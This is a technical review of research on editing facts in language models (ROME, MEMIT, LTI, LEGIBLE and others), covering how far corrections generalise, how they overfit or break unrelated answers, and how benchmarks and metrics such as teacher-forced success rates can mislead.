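These experiments change the test data and keep the source of the corrections fixed. They can show that an edited model gains accuracy on one kind of data and loses it on another. But the two test sets usually also differ in difficulty and starting accuracy, so the results cannot show how much of the difference is due to a distribution gap.

Varying the source of both the errors and the test data would solve this problem. Researchers would take two copies of a model, correct one on mistakes from source A and the other on the same number of mistakes from source B, and test both on unseen examples from each source. Both copies would start with the same accuracy on each test set, so researchers could compare their gains directly. If each copy gains more than the other on examples from the source of its own corrections, then the source of the corrections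 matters.

On zsRE, this experiment would randomly split the test set in two, keeping all rewordings of a question in the same half. One copy of the model would receive corrections from Huang and colleagues' edit set and the other from the first half of the test set, and both would then answer the second half. If only the copy edited on test questions improved, the distribution gap would be a good explanation for the missing gain. If neither improved, a closer match between the edit and test sets would not have helped, and the more likely explanation would be that correcting one fact does little for the model's answers about others.

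## Whether a correction spreads beyond the edited example

Fixing a mistake may leave test accuracy unchanged because the model learns only the answer to that one question. The model would then still make related mistakes on any test set, including one matched to the edit set. Similarly, Huang and colleagues suggested that their patched model might slightly overfit the edited examples.

Overfitting can mean that an edit is too narrow, so the model gives the new answer to the edited question but cannot use it elsewhere, or that it is too broad, so the new answer replaces correct answers to other questions. Narrow edits leave test accuracy unchanged, and only broad ones can lower it, as happened on zsRE.

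### What else should change when a fact changes

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that have to change along with an edited one. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, but not change its answer about Prince's mother.

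They generated such questions for 4,000 edits and counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows accuracy for the language model LLaMA-7B on edits that give well-known subjects deliberately false facts. ROME changes the model's weights, while the alternative leaves them unchanged and adds the new fact to the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

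| What the question tests | Example | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Carminowe's siblings | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| A fact about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Another route to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Another name for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% |
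| Other right answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | 20.6% | 78.0% |

ROME's edits rarely carried over to facts that followed from the new one. After an edit, the model also gave wrong answers to about four in five of the other questions about the same subject that it had previously answered correctly.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the edited model's failures. The model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. In most failures, then, the edit changed the model's response but not to a correct answer, which we would not expect if the only problem were that edits are too narrow.

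### New answers in the wrong places

Zhang, Ye and colleagues studied these wrong changes more closely in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (ICLR 2025). In their main example, an edit teaches the model that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs" instead of naming a college. They call this "editing overfit" and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to detect it.

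EVOKE tests edited models with questions that resemble the edit but have a different correct answer. Some are multi-hop questions, which combine the new fact with another fact, like the one about the founder's college. Others keep the subject and change the relation ("When was Microsoft founded?") or keep the relation and change the subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). A fourth kind puts the new fact before a question about a different subject.

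For each question, the researchers compare the probability of the correct answer with the probability of the answer the edit taught. Their Editing Overfit Score is the share of questions on which the correct answer is more probable, so higher is better. (The paper's wording describes the opposite share, but the formula and the results fit this reading.)

They tested five editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B: fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. The table shows results for GPT-J. The "rewordings" column gives the share of reworded edit questions on which the new answer was more probable than the old one, and the last three columns give the Editing Overfit Score. LTI is the remedy they propose.

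| Editor | Rewordings | Probability of the taught answer, multi-hop | Multi-hop | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0.3% | 94.2% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.7% | 42.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% | 9.7% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 45.4% | 3.3% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| MEND | 54.2% | 3.9% | 84.4% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 99.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 6.8% | 79.6% |
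| ROME with LTI | 96.3% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 28.4% | 81.9% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 25.8% | 50.5% | 17.7% | 82.1% |
| MEMIT with LTI | 91.0% | 16.4% | 61.4% | 29.9% | 82.8% |

Edits made with limited fine-tuning and MEND failed on about half of the rewordings, which may be why these methods seem to do little damage on the multi-hop questions. The methods whose edits worked reliably also gave the new answer to questions where it didn't belong.

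ROME and fine-tuning damaged the answers to different questions. ROME tied the new answer to the subject, so "Steve Jobs" became a likely reply to almost any question about Microsoft, but answers about other companies suffered little. Fine-tuning did great harm to answers to questions with the same relation. Most questions in an ordinary test set concern subjects that no edit mentioned, so held-out accuracy would reflect much of the damage from fine-tuning but miss much of the damage from ROME.

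Extra training examples did not always help. When Zhang and colleagues added rewordings of the edited fact to MEMIT's training, it did worse on every test except rewordings, perhaps because the model learned to give the new answer however the question was phrased. But adding other facts about the same subject reduced this overfitting.

Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a guide. They put the new fact in its prompt and record how it represents the subject and which answers it considers likely. The editor then minimises

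L = λ·L_subject + β·L_output + α·L_new

The first two terms penalise differences from the recorded subject representation and answer probabilities, and the last is the usual loss for the new answer. The method works only if the unedited model can use a fact given in its prompt.

Adding LTI to ROME doubled its multi-hop score, from 34.9% to 69.8%, but did not raise the average probability of the correct multi-hop answer. That probability was 5.2% before editing, 18.0% after ROME and 17.2% after ROME with LTI. LTI instead made the wrong answer less likely, so it addresses edits that are too broad more than edits that are too narrow.

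### Negated questions and true-or-false questions

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu et al., October 2025) argues more broadly that locate-then-edit methods succeed by finding shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack does when it adds a little meaningless noise to a picture of a panda and makes a classifier label it a gibbon. These methods look for the smallest change at the last token of the subject's name that produces the desired answer. This objective doesn't require the model to take account of the other words in the sentence.

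One of the researchers' tests adds the word "not" to the prompt. They use an edit to teach the model that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then ask it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would now be wrong. They also do the reverse, teaching the model that her mother language is not English and asking it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is".

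Another test keeps the same fact but changes the form of the answer. The model must judge whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false, so it can no longer succeed by producing the word "English".

They applied nine editors to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the taught answer after editing with MEMIT and its score on the true-or-false test.

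| Dataset | Taught "is", asked "is" | Taught "is", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is" | True-or-false test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |

The two middle columns should be close to zero. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the taught answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, so Liu, Xu and colleagues overstate the results for that dataset when they say that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets.

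A bigger problem is that the edited model isn't compared with the unedited one, since language models often ignore "not" even without editing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unedited models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models repeated the correct answer they had given to the question without "not". Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model in the table, did so for 57% of questions from one collection of facts and 87% from another. The edited model's failure rates on three of the four datasets fall in the same range.

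A model that mostly ignores "not" would also learn much the same thing from "is English" and "is not English", so the reversed test has the same weakness. Editing could still worsen the problem, because editing methods are designed to make the new answer highly probable, and Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. To measure any extra harm, researchers could ask the unedited model the same negated questions and count how often it gives its old answer.

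The true-or-false results are stronger evidence that edits can be too narrow. With MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 93.4% of the edits to Multi-CounterFact but scored 37.3% on the true-or-false test. The researchers excluded statements that the model called true both before and after editing, so a model whose judgements never changed would score zero, and 37.3% is not worse than guessing. The edits changed many judgements, but far fewer judgements than direct answers.

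### Letting the model write out its answer

In October 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues, including several of the EVOKE researchers, returned to EVOKE's multi-hop questions in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They kept the old editors but changed how they tested the models. The usual test measures the probability of an answer immediately after the question. They instead sent the question as an ordinary chat message and let the model write a full reply.

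Another language model then scored each reply from 0 to 5 on whether it reasoned from the new fact, and the researchers converted the averages to a 100-point scale. On 100 replies, the model's scores agreed closely with human raters' scores (a correlation of 0.88). The table gives the averages.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
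| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

One edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central, a German railway station, to Switzerland. When asked for the official languages of the station's country, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that the station is in Switzerland and then listed German, French, Italian and Romansh.

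Replies tended to either succeed or fail completely. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies received the top score and 24.2% received zero. Among the correct replies, 81.3% worked through the intermediate fact before reaching the answer.

Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to language models' growing ability to combine facts, and scores do rise from the weakest model to the strongest. But Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small model, already scored 49.6 with ROME, only 16 points below Qwen3.5-9B, so the change of test probably explains more of the improvement than the change of model. The edits also remained too broad. By the older probability measure, Qwen3.5-9B still preferred the taught answer to the correct one on 67% of same-subject questions after ROME and 75% after MEMIT.

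Their theoretical argument bears directly on held-out accuracy because an edit request specifies only what the model should say in reply to one prompt. Many different sets of weights satisfy that request, and they can produce different answers to every other prompt. Two editors with success rates of 100% can therefore have quite different effects on test-set accuracy. Even minor settings make a difference. On Llama 3.1, lowering MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01, with more training steps, gave better results than adding LTI on every measure they compared.

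These tests each followed a single edit, so they don't show how well a model uses thousands of accumulated corrections. The BART model in the zsRE experiment also had to give a short answer without first working through intermediate facts.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) explains more fully why direct answers fail. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state directly, the model must first represent the country internally and then look up its head of state. Shi tested questions like this, in which the taught answer is only an intermediate step.

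After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of these questions, which require combining two facts without writing anything down. This is hard for any model, so Shi also tested the unedited models on facts they already knew, and they succeeded 51% to 54% of the time. The gap of more than 20 points is a much better measure of how narrow the edits were than the 30% alone.

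The cause appears to be where fine-tuning stores the change. The model looks up the head of state using its middle-layer representation of "the country she is a citizen of", and fine-tuning leaves that representation about as far from Japan as before. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5-7B.

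Shi's editor, LEGIBLE, makes this change during training. It minimises

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary training loss on the new fact. L_read is the squared distance between the model's representation of "the country she is a citizen of" and its normal representation of "Japan", divided by the squared length of the "Japan" representation. L_keep penalises changes to the corresponding representations for a few other people. The table shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B.

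| Editor | Two-step questions | Correct answers kept, same relation | Correct answers kept, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, using its own facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

Fine-tuning again missed related cases and changed unrelated ones. LEGIBLE reduced both problems, but the two do not always improve together. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing a fact into several layers raised ROME's accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, but with a trade-off against specificity (leaving unrelated facts unchanged).

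Shi's results also help explain those of Ye and colleagues. A model that can output a new fact but not use it internally can write the fact out first. Once "Switzerland" is in the text, the model can process it like any other word and answer the rest of the question from its existing knowledge.

### Telling narrow edits, broad edits and a distribution gap apart

Suppose a model wrongly places a museum in Lyon and an editor corrects this to Paris. Test accuracy might fail to rise for any of these reasons:

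- The edit is too narrow. The test set asks which river runs through the museum's city, and the model still answers "the Rhône".
- The edit is too broad. The test set asks who designed the museum, and the model, which used to know, now answers "Paris".
- The edit has the right scope, but few test questions fall within it. The model answers every question about the museum correctly, and the test set is about football.

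Only the last of these can be a distribution gap, and it isn't always one. A test set from the same source may also contain no questions about the museum, because the source covers so many facts.

To distinguish them, researchers need to know which test questions each correction ought to affect. Let c be the share of the original model's test errors that fall within the proper scope of at least one edit, and let g be the share of those errors that the edited model gets right. If editing repairs nothing outside that scope, the repair rate is

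r = c·g

The edits are too narrow if g is low and too broad if the break rate b is high. A low c means that the corrections have little to repair in the test set. If c is much higher on a matched held-out set, a distribution gap is responsible, but if c is low there too, closer matching would not help.

For example, if 20 of 4,000 test errors fall within the scope of the edits, c is 0.5%, and doubling g from 50% to 100% would repair ten more errors. An editor such as LEGIBLE could therefore spread corrections far better than other editors and show almost no advantage on such a test set.

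For factual questions, researchers could estimate c by matching each test question's subject and relation to those of the edits, then following links between facts one step further. To estimate g when c is small, they would have to write extra questions within each edit's scope, as EVOKE and RippleEdits do.

On zsRE, Transformer-Patcher gave the corrected answer to 81% of rewordings of the edited questions, so its edits were not too narrow, at least for rewordings. But its test accuracy fell, which can happen only if edits break correct answers. Some of its edits were therefore too broad, regardless of how the edit set and the test set differed.

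Those newly wrong test answers would help identify the cause. Each patch pushes the model towards the answer to one corrected question. If many of the wrong answers were ones the editor had taught for other questions, patches were probably responding to the wrong inputs, much as in EVOKE. If most were unrelated to anything taught, interference among thousands of small changes would be the more likely cause. Anyone who reran the experiment could check this from the saved predictions.

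## Benchmarks of real errors and checks of general ability

Almost all tests of model editors measure how well they turn true answers into false ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that these tests are a poor guide to how well an editor fixes mistakes. They cite earlier work that found it easier to give a model a false belief than to correct a mistaken one, so success rates on these tests probably overstate how well editors correct real errors.

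The alternative is to collect questions that a model actually gets wrong. Collecting them becomes harder as models improve, because a strong model's errors are on difficult questions, such as graduate-level science, that few people can label reliably. Working out what else should change after each correction takes even more expertise.

Even simple facts can have bad labels. Hase and colleagues point out that zsRE labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. CounterFact, a popular collection of false facts for testing editors, treats "actor" as Tom Hanks's only profession, although a Google search lists 13.

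As a workaround, researchers can edit in facts newer than the model's training data, as the WikiBigEdit benchmark does, but these may not represent older facts that the model has learned wrongly. Researchers can also train errors into a model and then correct them, but then the results may depend on how they introduced the errors.

### Questions that models get wrong

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing on models' real errors. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions. They asked each model every question and edited it only on the ones it got wrong, which came to 12,715 for Llama-2-7B-chat, 10,467 for Llama-3-8B and 10,213 for Mistral-7B.

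Some of the answers supplied with these datasets are wrong, so a successful edit can teach the model something false. For example, QAEdit lists Mary Kom, a boxer who joined in 2016, as the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, but the dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale was nominated in 1952.

Yang, Sun and colleagues also changed how they tested the edited models. In the usual test, the model receives only the question and predicts the answer one token at a time. After each prediction, the tester supplies the correct token before the model predicts the next one, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would write "Pablo Coppola" on its own. The tester replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio", and the model gets credit for "Coppola" (treating each word as one token). The test also stops at the length of the right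 answer, so the tester doesn't score anything the model would have written after that.

In the more realistic test, the model is given a short instruction and then the question, and it writes its own answer until it stops without being cut off. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether the whole answer is correct.

Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% when applied to Llama-2-7B-chat one question at a time, with the original model restored after each edit. Earlier work had reported about 96%. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains only on the words of the new answer, did best at 61.1%, and GRACE did worst at 1.2%.

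The next table shows how each change to the test affected the success rate on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
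| Judge marks the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop in score came when the model had to end its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text, for example by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The judge's instructions are to mark a repeated answer wrong, though many users would accept it. The realistic score therefore underestimates how often an edit taught the model the fact.

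The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points when an instruction came before the question, but by 1.8 points when it did not. ROME's final score is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% that Yang, Sun and colleagues report for all of Llama-3-8B's errors, since chance would rarely move the result for a random sample of 3,000 by more than two points.

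A model may therefore still make the mistake even when the reported success rate is high. This is less of a concern in the zsRE experiment with Transformer-Patcher, because answers there had to match the reference exactly.

### Separating the test procedure from the data

Yang, Sun and colleagues also ran both tests on two older datasets, making it possible to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the questions. The table shows success rates for single edits, averaged over all the editors and models.

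| Dataset | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The success rate falls by 56.7 points from the usual test on zsRE to the realistic test on QAEdit. The change of procedure accounts for 51.8 of these points and the change of data for 4.9. When the starting point is CounterFact, the procedure accounts for 40.8 points and the data for 16.8. The three datasets look equally hard under the usual test because nearly every edit succeeds.

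The effect of the dataset differs between editors. ROME and MEMIT scored 5 to 16 points lower on QAEdit than on zsRE with all three models, whereas FT-M scored higher on QAEdit with two of the three. Yang, Sun and colleagues describe the edits in both older datasets as counterfactual, so the lower average on QAEdit fits the claim that real mistakes are harder to correct. This support is weak because the questions also differ in other ways.

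### A thousand corrections in a row

They then made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model, using questions that all three models had got wrong. The average success rate at the end was 9.3%. They say this figure excludes FT-M, but the results in their table average 9.3% only with FT-M included, and about 3% without it.

FT-M still got 40.5% of its corrected questions right, but its locality score on unrelated questions was only 7% on Llama-2-7B-chat, 20% on Mistral-7B and below 1% on Llama-3-8B. GRACE had the opposite problem, with perfect locality and a success rate of about 2%. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty had failed in a similar way in the zsRE experiment.

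Grouping the edits did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, and FT-M did best when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama-3-8B.

QAEdit would suit a direct test of held-out accuracy, which Yang, Sun and colleagues did not run. Researchers could correct half of a model's errors and then ask it the remaining questions. The uncorrected errors would give the repair rate, and the questions the model answered correctly before editing (6,534 for Llama-2-7B-chat) would give the break rate. These questions come from the same datasets as the corrections, so a distribution gap could not explain a disappointing result.

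### Verified hallucinations

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, noticed a different flaw in the older benchmarks. Before any editing, Llama-2-7B scored 37.5% on the zsRE edits, 47.4% on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61.4% on a set of biographies, so an editor that did nothing would get these same scores.

HalluEditBench tests editors only on questions the model got wrong before editing, so accuracy starts at zero. The questions come from a set of 143,557 Wikidata facts on 26 topics, after removing facts with more than one right answer. Llama-2-7B got 12,619 of these questions wrong, Llama-3-8B 13,210 and Mistral-7B 14,366. The benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 errors from each model for the editors to correct.

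FT-M scored almost 100% on all three older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Removing the questions that the model already answered correctly cannot fully explain this gap. If FT-M had corrected 60% of Llama-2-7B's errors on zsRE and kept the model's correct answers, it would have scored only 75% there. The easier testing procedure probably also raised the older scores.

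The change affected the ranking of editors. On zsRE with Llama-2-7B, the order from best to worst was LoRA, FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L (an older form of fine-tuning). On HalluEditBench, FT-M dropped behind ROME and MEMIT, and the other four kept their order. GRACE and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, did better than all five.

GRACE thus ranks first on HalluEditBench and last on QAEdit, probably because of how the test question is worded. GRACE responds only to inputs close to the edited question, and HalluEditBench repeats that question exactly. On QAEdit, the added instruction alone cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%.

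Huang, Chen and colleagues also asked about each fact in other ways, such as rewordings, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions. The unedited models got some of these right, so whether a model "has" an error depends partly on the form of the question. Editing with GRACE lowered accuracy on all of these question types, and FT-L and LoRA lowered it on some. Only in-context editing brought more than a slight improvement. A correction can therefore lower accuracy even on other questions about the fact it corrects.

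Results were similar on questions that required further reasoning from the corrected fact. In-context editing helped a little, and most other editors left the models less accurate than before editing.

The locality scores were also poor. On both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, every editor except FT-M and in-context editing changed more than 60% of the answers to questions about other facts concerning the same subject. These questions are harder than the unrelated ones in the QAEdit experiments, where a single edit usually changed few answers.

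### General ability after many edits

Researchers can also look for damage by testing the edited model on standard benchmarks unrelated to the edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* after applying sequences of CounterFact edits, which insert false facts. Such edits could hardly improve the scores, so these experiments mostly measure how many correct answers become wrong. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing. PMET is a locate-then-edit method similar to MEMIT.

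| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 42.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 | – | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 0% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of zero means the model no longer produces usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models replied to every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect". This failure is far more severe than Transformer-Patcher's small loss on zsRE.

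Two columns of the table conflict with the QAEdit study, which also tested Llama-2-7B-chat after 1,000 CounterFact edits. In that study, GRACE left unrelated answers untouched, as expected from its design, and MEND destroyed nearly all of them. Li and colleagues found that MEND did no harm to the chat model either. This may be because MEND's edits did not accumulate in their runs, but the paper does not report how many edits worked. The results for ROME and MEMIT are more reliable, since both studies found that these methods collapse.

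Li and colleagues also conclude that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, lose ability more slowly than base models. Their results for MEMIT on Llama-2-7B support this. After 100 edits, the base model lost 4.5 of its 14.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the chat model lost 1.8 of its 20.3. On Mistral-7B, however, the instruction-tuned version lost ability faster. After 100 edits it scored zero on all four benchmarks, while the base version still scored 24.6% on MMLU.

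Their finding that larger models suffer less has even weaker support. They compared Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all of which scored close to chance on MMLU before editing. After ten ROME edits, the models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters still scored 25.5% and 22.7%, but those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion scored below 3%. The MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are identical to the last digit, presumably because of a copying error.

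Newer editors do much less damage. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents NMKE, which restricts each edit to a small set of neurons. It scores every neuron in a feed-forward layer by how much amplifying it raises the probability of the target answer, then selects the neurons that help across many prompts or help strongly on at least one. The number selected depends on how evenly the scores are spread. NMKE computes the weight change with AlphaEdit, an earlier locate-then-edit method designed to avoid disturbing stored knowledge.

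In tests of the editing methods NMKE and AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received up to 5,000 edits, one at a time. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing code, had fallen to zero by 1,500 edits. With NMKE, it still scored 59% on MMLU after 5,000. After 2,000 zsRE edits, NMKE had a success rate of 94% and a locality score of 71%, compared with 32% and 6% for AlphaEdit.

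The success rates follow the testing conventions that Yang, Sun and colleagues criticise, so they may be inflated. The scores on general benchmarks don't have this problem. They show that thousands of edits need not ruin a model's general ability, but an unchanged MMLU score doesn't show that the model has improved.

### Cases where correcting errors raised accuracy

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), Gupta, Mondal and colleagues report large gains from correcting a model's own mistakes. They trained GPT-2 XL to judge whether simple statements, such as "A man swallows a paintball", are plausible. They then corrected its wrong judgements with a version of MEMIT that can act on the subject, verb or object of the sentence, and compared this with further fine-tuning on the same errors. The table shows the F1 scores on PEP3k, one of their two datasets.

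| Method | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | F1 (76.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified MEMIT, editing the verb | 88.3% | 7.0% | 91.9% |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at its best F1 | 50.8% | 9.8% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 98.9% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

On the other dataset, 20Q, F1 rose from 75.8% to 86.5% with the settings that had worked best on validation data.

Gupta and colleagues measured these F1 gains on the same statements whose errors they had corrected, so the gains do not show higher held-out accuracy. They used separate validation data only to choose settings such as the learning rate and the layers to edit. They did not test whether correcting one set of statements improved the model's judgements on another.

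The fixed-length fine-tuning run corrected almost every error in the set, but F1 on the same set fell by nearly 20 points because the model got more than half of its previously correct answers wrong. A distribution gap cannot have contributed to the drop, since the corrections and the F1 score were measured on the same set.

The modified MEMIT never trained on the right answers, so it would probably break about 7% of them on new statements from the same source too. If F1 behaves like accuracy here (the formula for repairs and breaks gives almost exactly the reported gain), the editor would have to repair about 23% of unseen errors to offset that loss.

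Gupta and colleagues' tests of related statements suggest that this would be difficult. For each error that two GPT-2 models shared, the researchers wrote close variants that should have the same label, as well as statements giving reasons for the label. The variants of "Soil absorbs oil" included "Dirt absorbs oil" and "Dirt soaks up oil". Correcting the original errors raised accuracy on these related statements from 26.5% to 46.3%, a net repair of about 27% of the errors on them. Unseen errors would mostly have much less in common with the corrections, so their repair rate would probably be lower. The edits also wrongly changed 42% of the model's judgements on neighbouring statements, such as "Rocks absorb oil".

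*DUNE*, a benchmark by Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023), tests corrections that should spread further, because many state a principle or describe a bias. One edit states that a tiger population without males will die out, and the test question is what will happen if the only Siberian tigers left are female. There are 951 edits and 6,092 such questions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote most of the questions from the edits, so the questions are not independent of the edits. Every question also falls within the scope of a particular edit, so the benchmark does not measure ordinary held-out accuracy. Even when the researchers put the relevant edit in the prompt, the models did not answer every question correctly.

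The clearest held-out gains come from Lin and colleagues' experiment with a stream of unfamiliar questions, where the held-out questions came from the same datasets as the mistakes. But a shared source does not guarantee a gain. Tokui and colleagues also took their repair and test images from the same dataset, and their method made one traffic-sign classifier more accurate and another less accurate.

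## Choosing metrics when comparing editors

An editor can fix every error it is given and still leave the model less accurate on a test set, so which of two editors ranks higher depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. Each of the five questions below needs its own metric.

| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Did the editor fix this error? | Success rate | Whether the fix survives later edits |
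| Does the fix last? | Edit retain rate | Effects on all other inputs |
| Will users meet fewer errors on this stream? | Number of edits (E) against initial mistakes (N) | How good the final model is |
| Is the model better on another population? | Accuracy on a test set from that population, before and after editing | Which answers changed |
| Did anything else change? | Share of the original predictions that the edited model keeps | Whether the changes were improvements |

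The success rate also depends on how the tester collects the answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues showed that teacher forcing inflates it, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the inflation gets worse as edits accumulate. Comparisons over long editing runs should therefore use answers that the models generate without teacher forcing.

Another weakness of the success rate and the edit retain rate is that they test each editor on a different set of examples. In the long zsRE run, the edit retain rate covered 2,308 edits for Transformer-Patcher and 2,821 for fine-tuning. An editor that prevents a mistake before it occurs gets no credit for it in either rate. Lin and colleagues left their version of the success rate out of their overall score for this reason. A simple remedy is to test every final model on the same list of N mistakes made by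 the original model.

### Three views of the right yardstick

Suppose editing corrects R wrong test answers, breaks B correct ones, and replaces C wrong answers with different wrong answers. Test accuracy rises with R − B. De Cao and colleagues use "retain accuracy" for the share of original predictions that editing leaves unchanged, which falls with R + B + C. Each correction therefore raises test accuracy but lowers retain accuracy.

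The best argument for test accuracy is that users need correct answers, whether or not the model used to give different ones. Test accuracy also allows a fair comparison with retraining, which changes many predictions. It is the right metric when the test set is a random sample of what the model will face, the labels are correct, and all errors are about equally harmful. The FEVER test set doesn't meet the first condition, because annotators wrote the claims and the researchers then balanced the labels.

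De Cao and colleagues want an editor to preserve the model's original predictions, whether right or wrong. They also want to preserve its probabilities, since other software may rely on them and would need recalibrating if they changed. Their results show that two methods can have similar accuracy but differ in how many predictions they preserve. On question answering, their hypernetwork editor, when allowed repeated updates, kept 97.8% of the original predictions, while fine-tuning the first layer kept 91.4%, yet both lost about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

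Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, make a similar case for current language models. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference answers. The usual teacher-forced score was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so it depended little on whether the model knew the answer. An unedited model would score about 39% for locality on this measure, although its behaviour had not changed. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without reference answers.

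Keeping a model's predictions unchanged is the right goal when people or other systems depend on its current behaviour, for instance after an audit. It makes less sense for a model like the one in the zsRE experiment, which got 77% of the test questions wrong, because few operators would want to keep those wrong answers.

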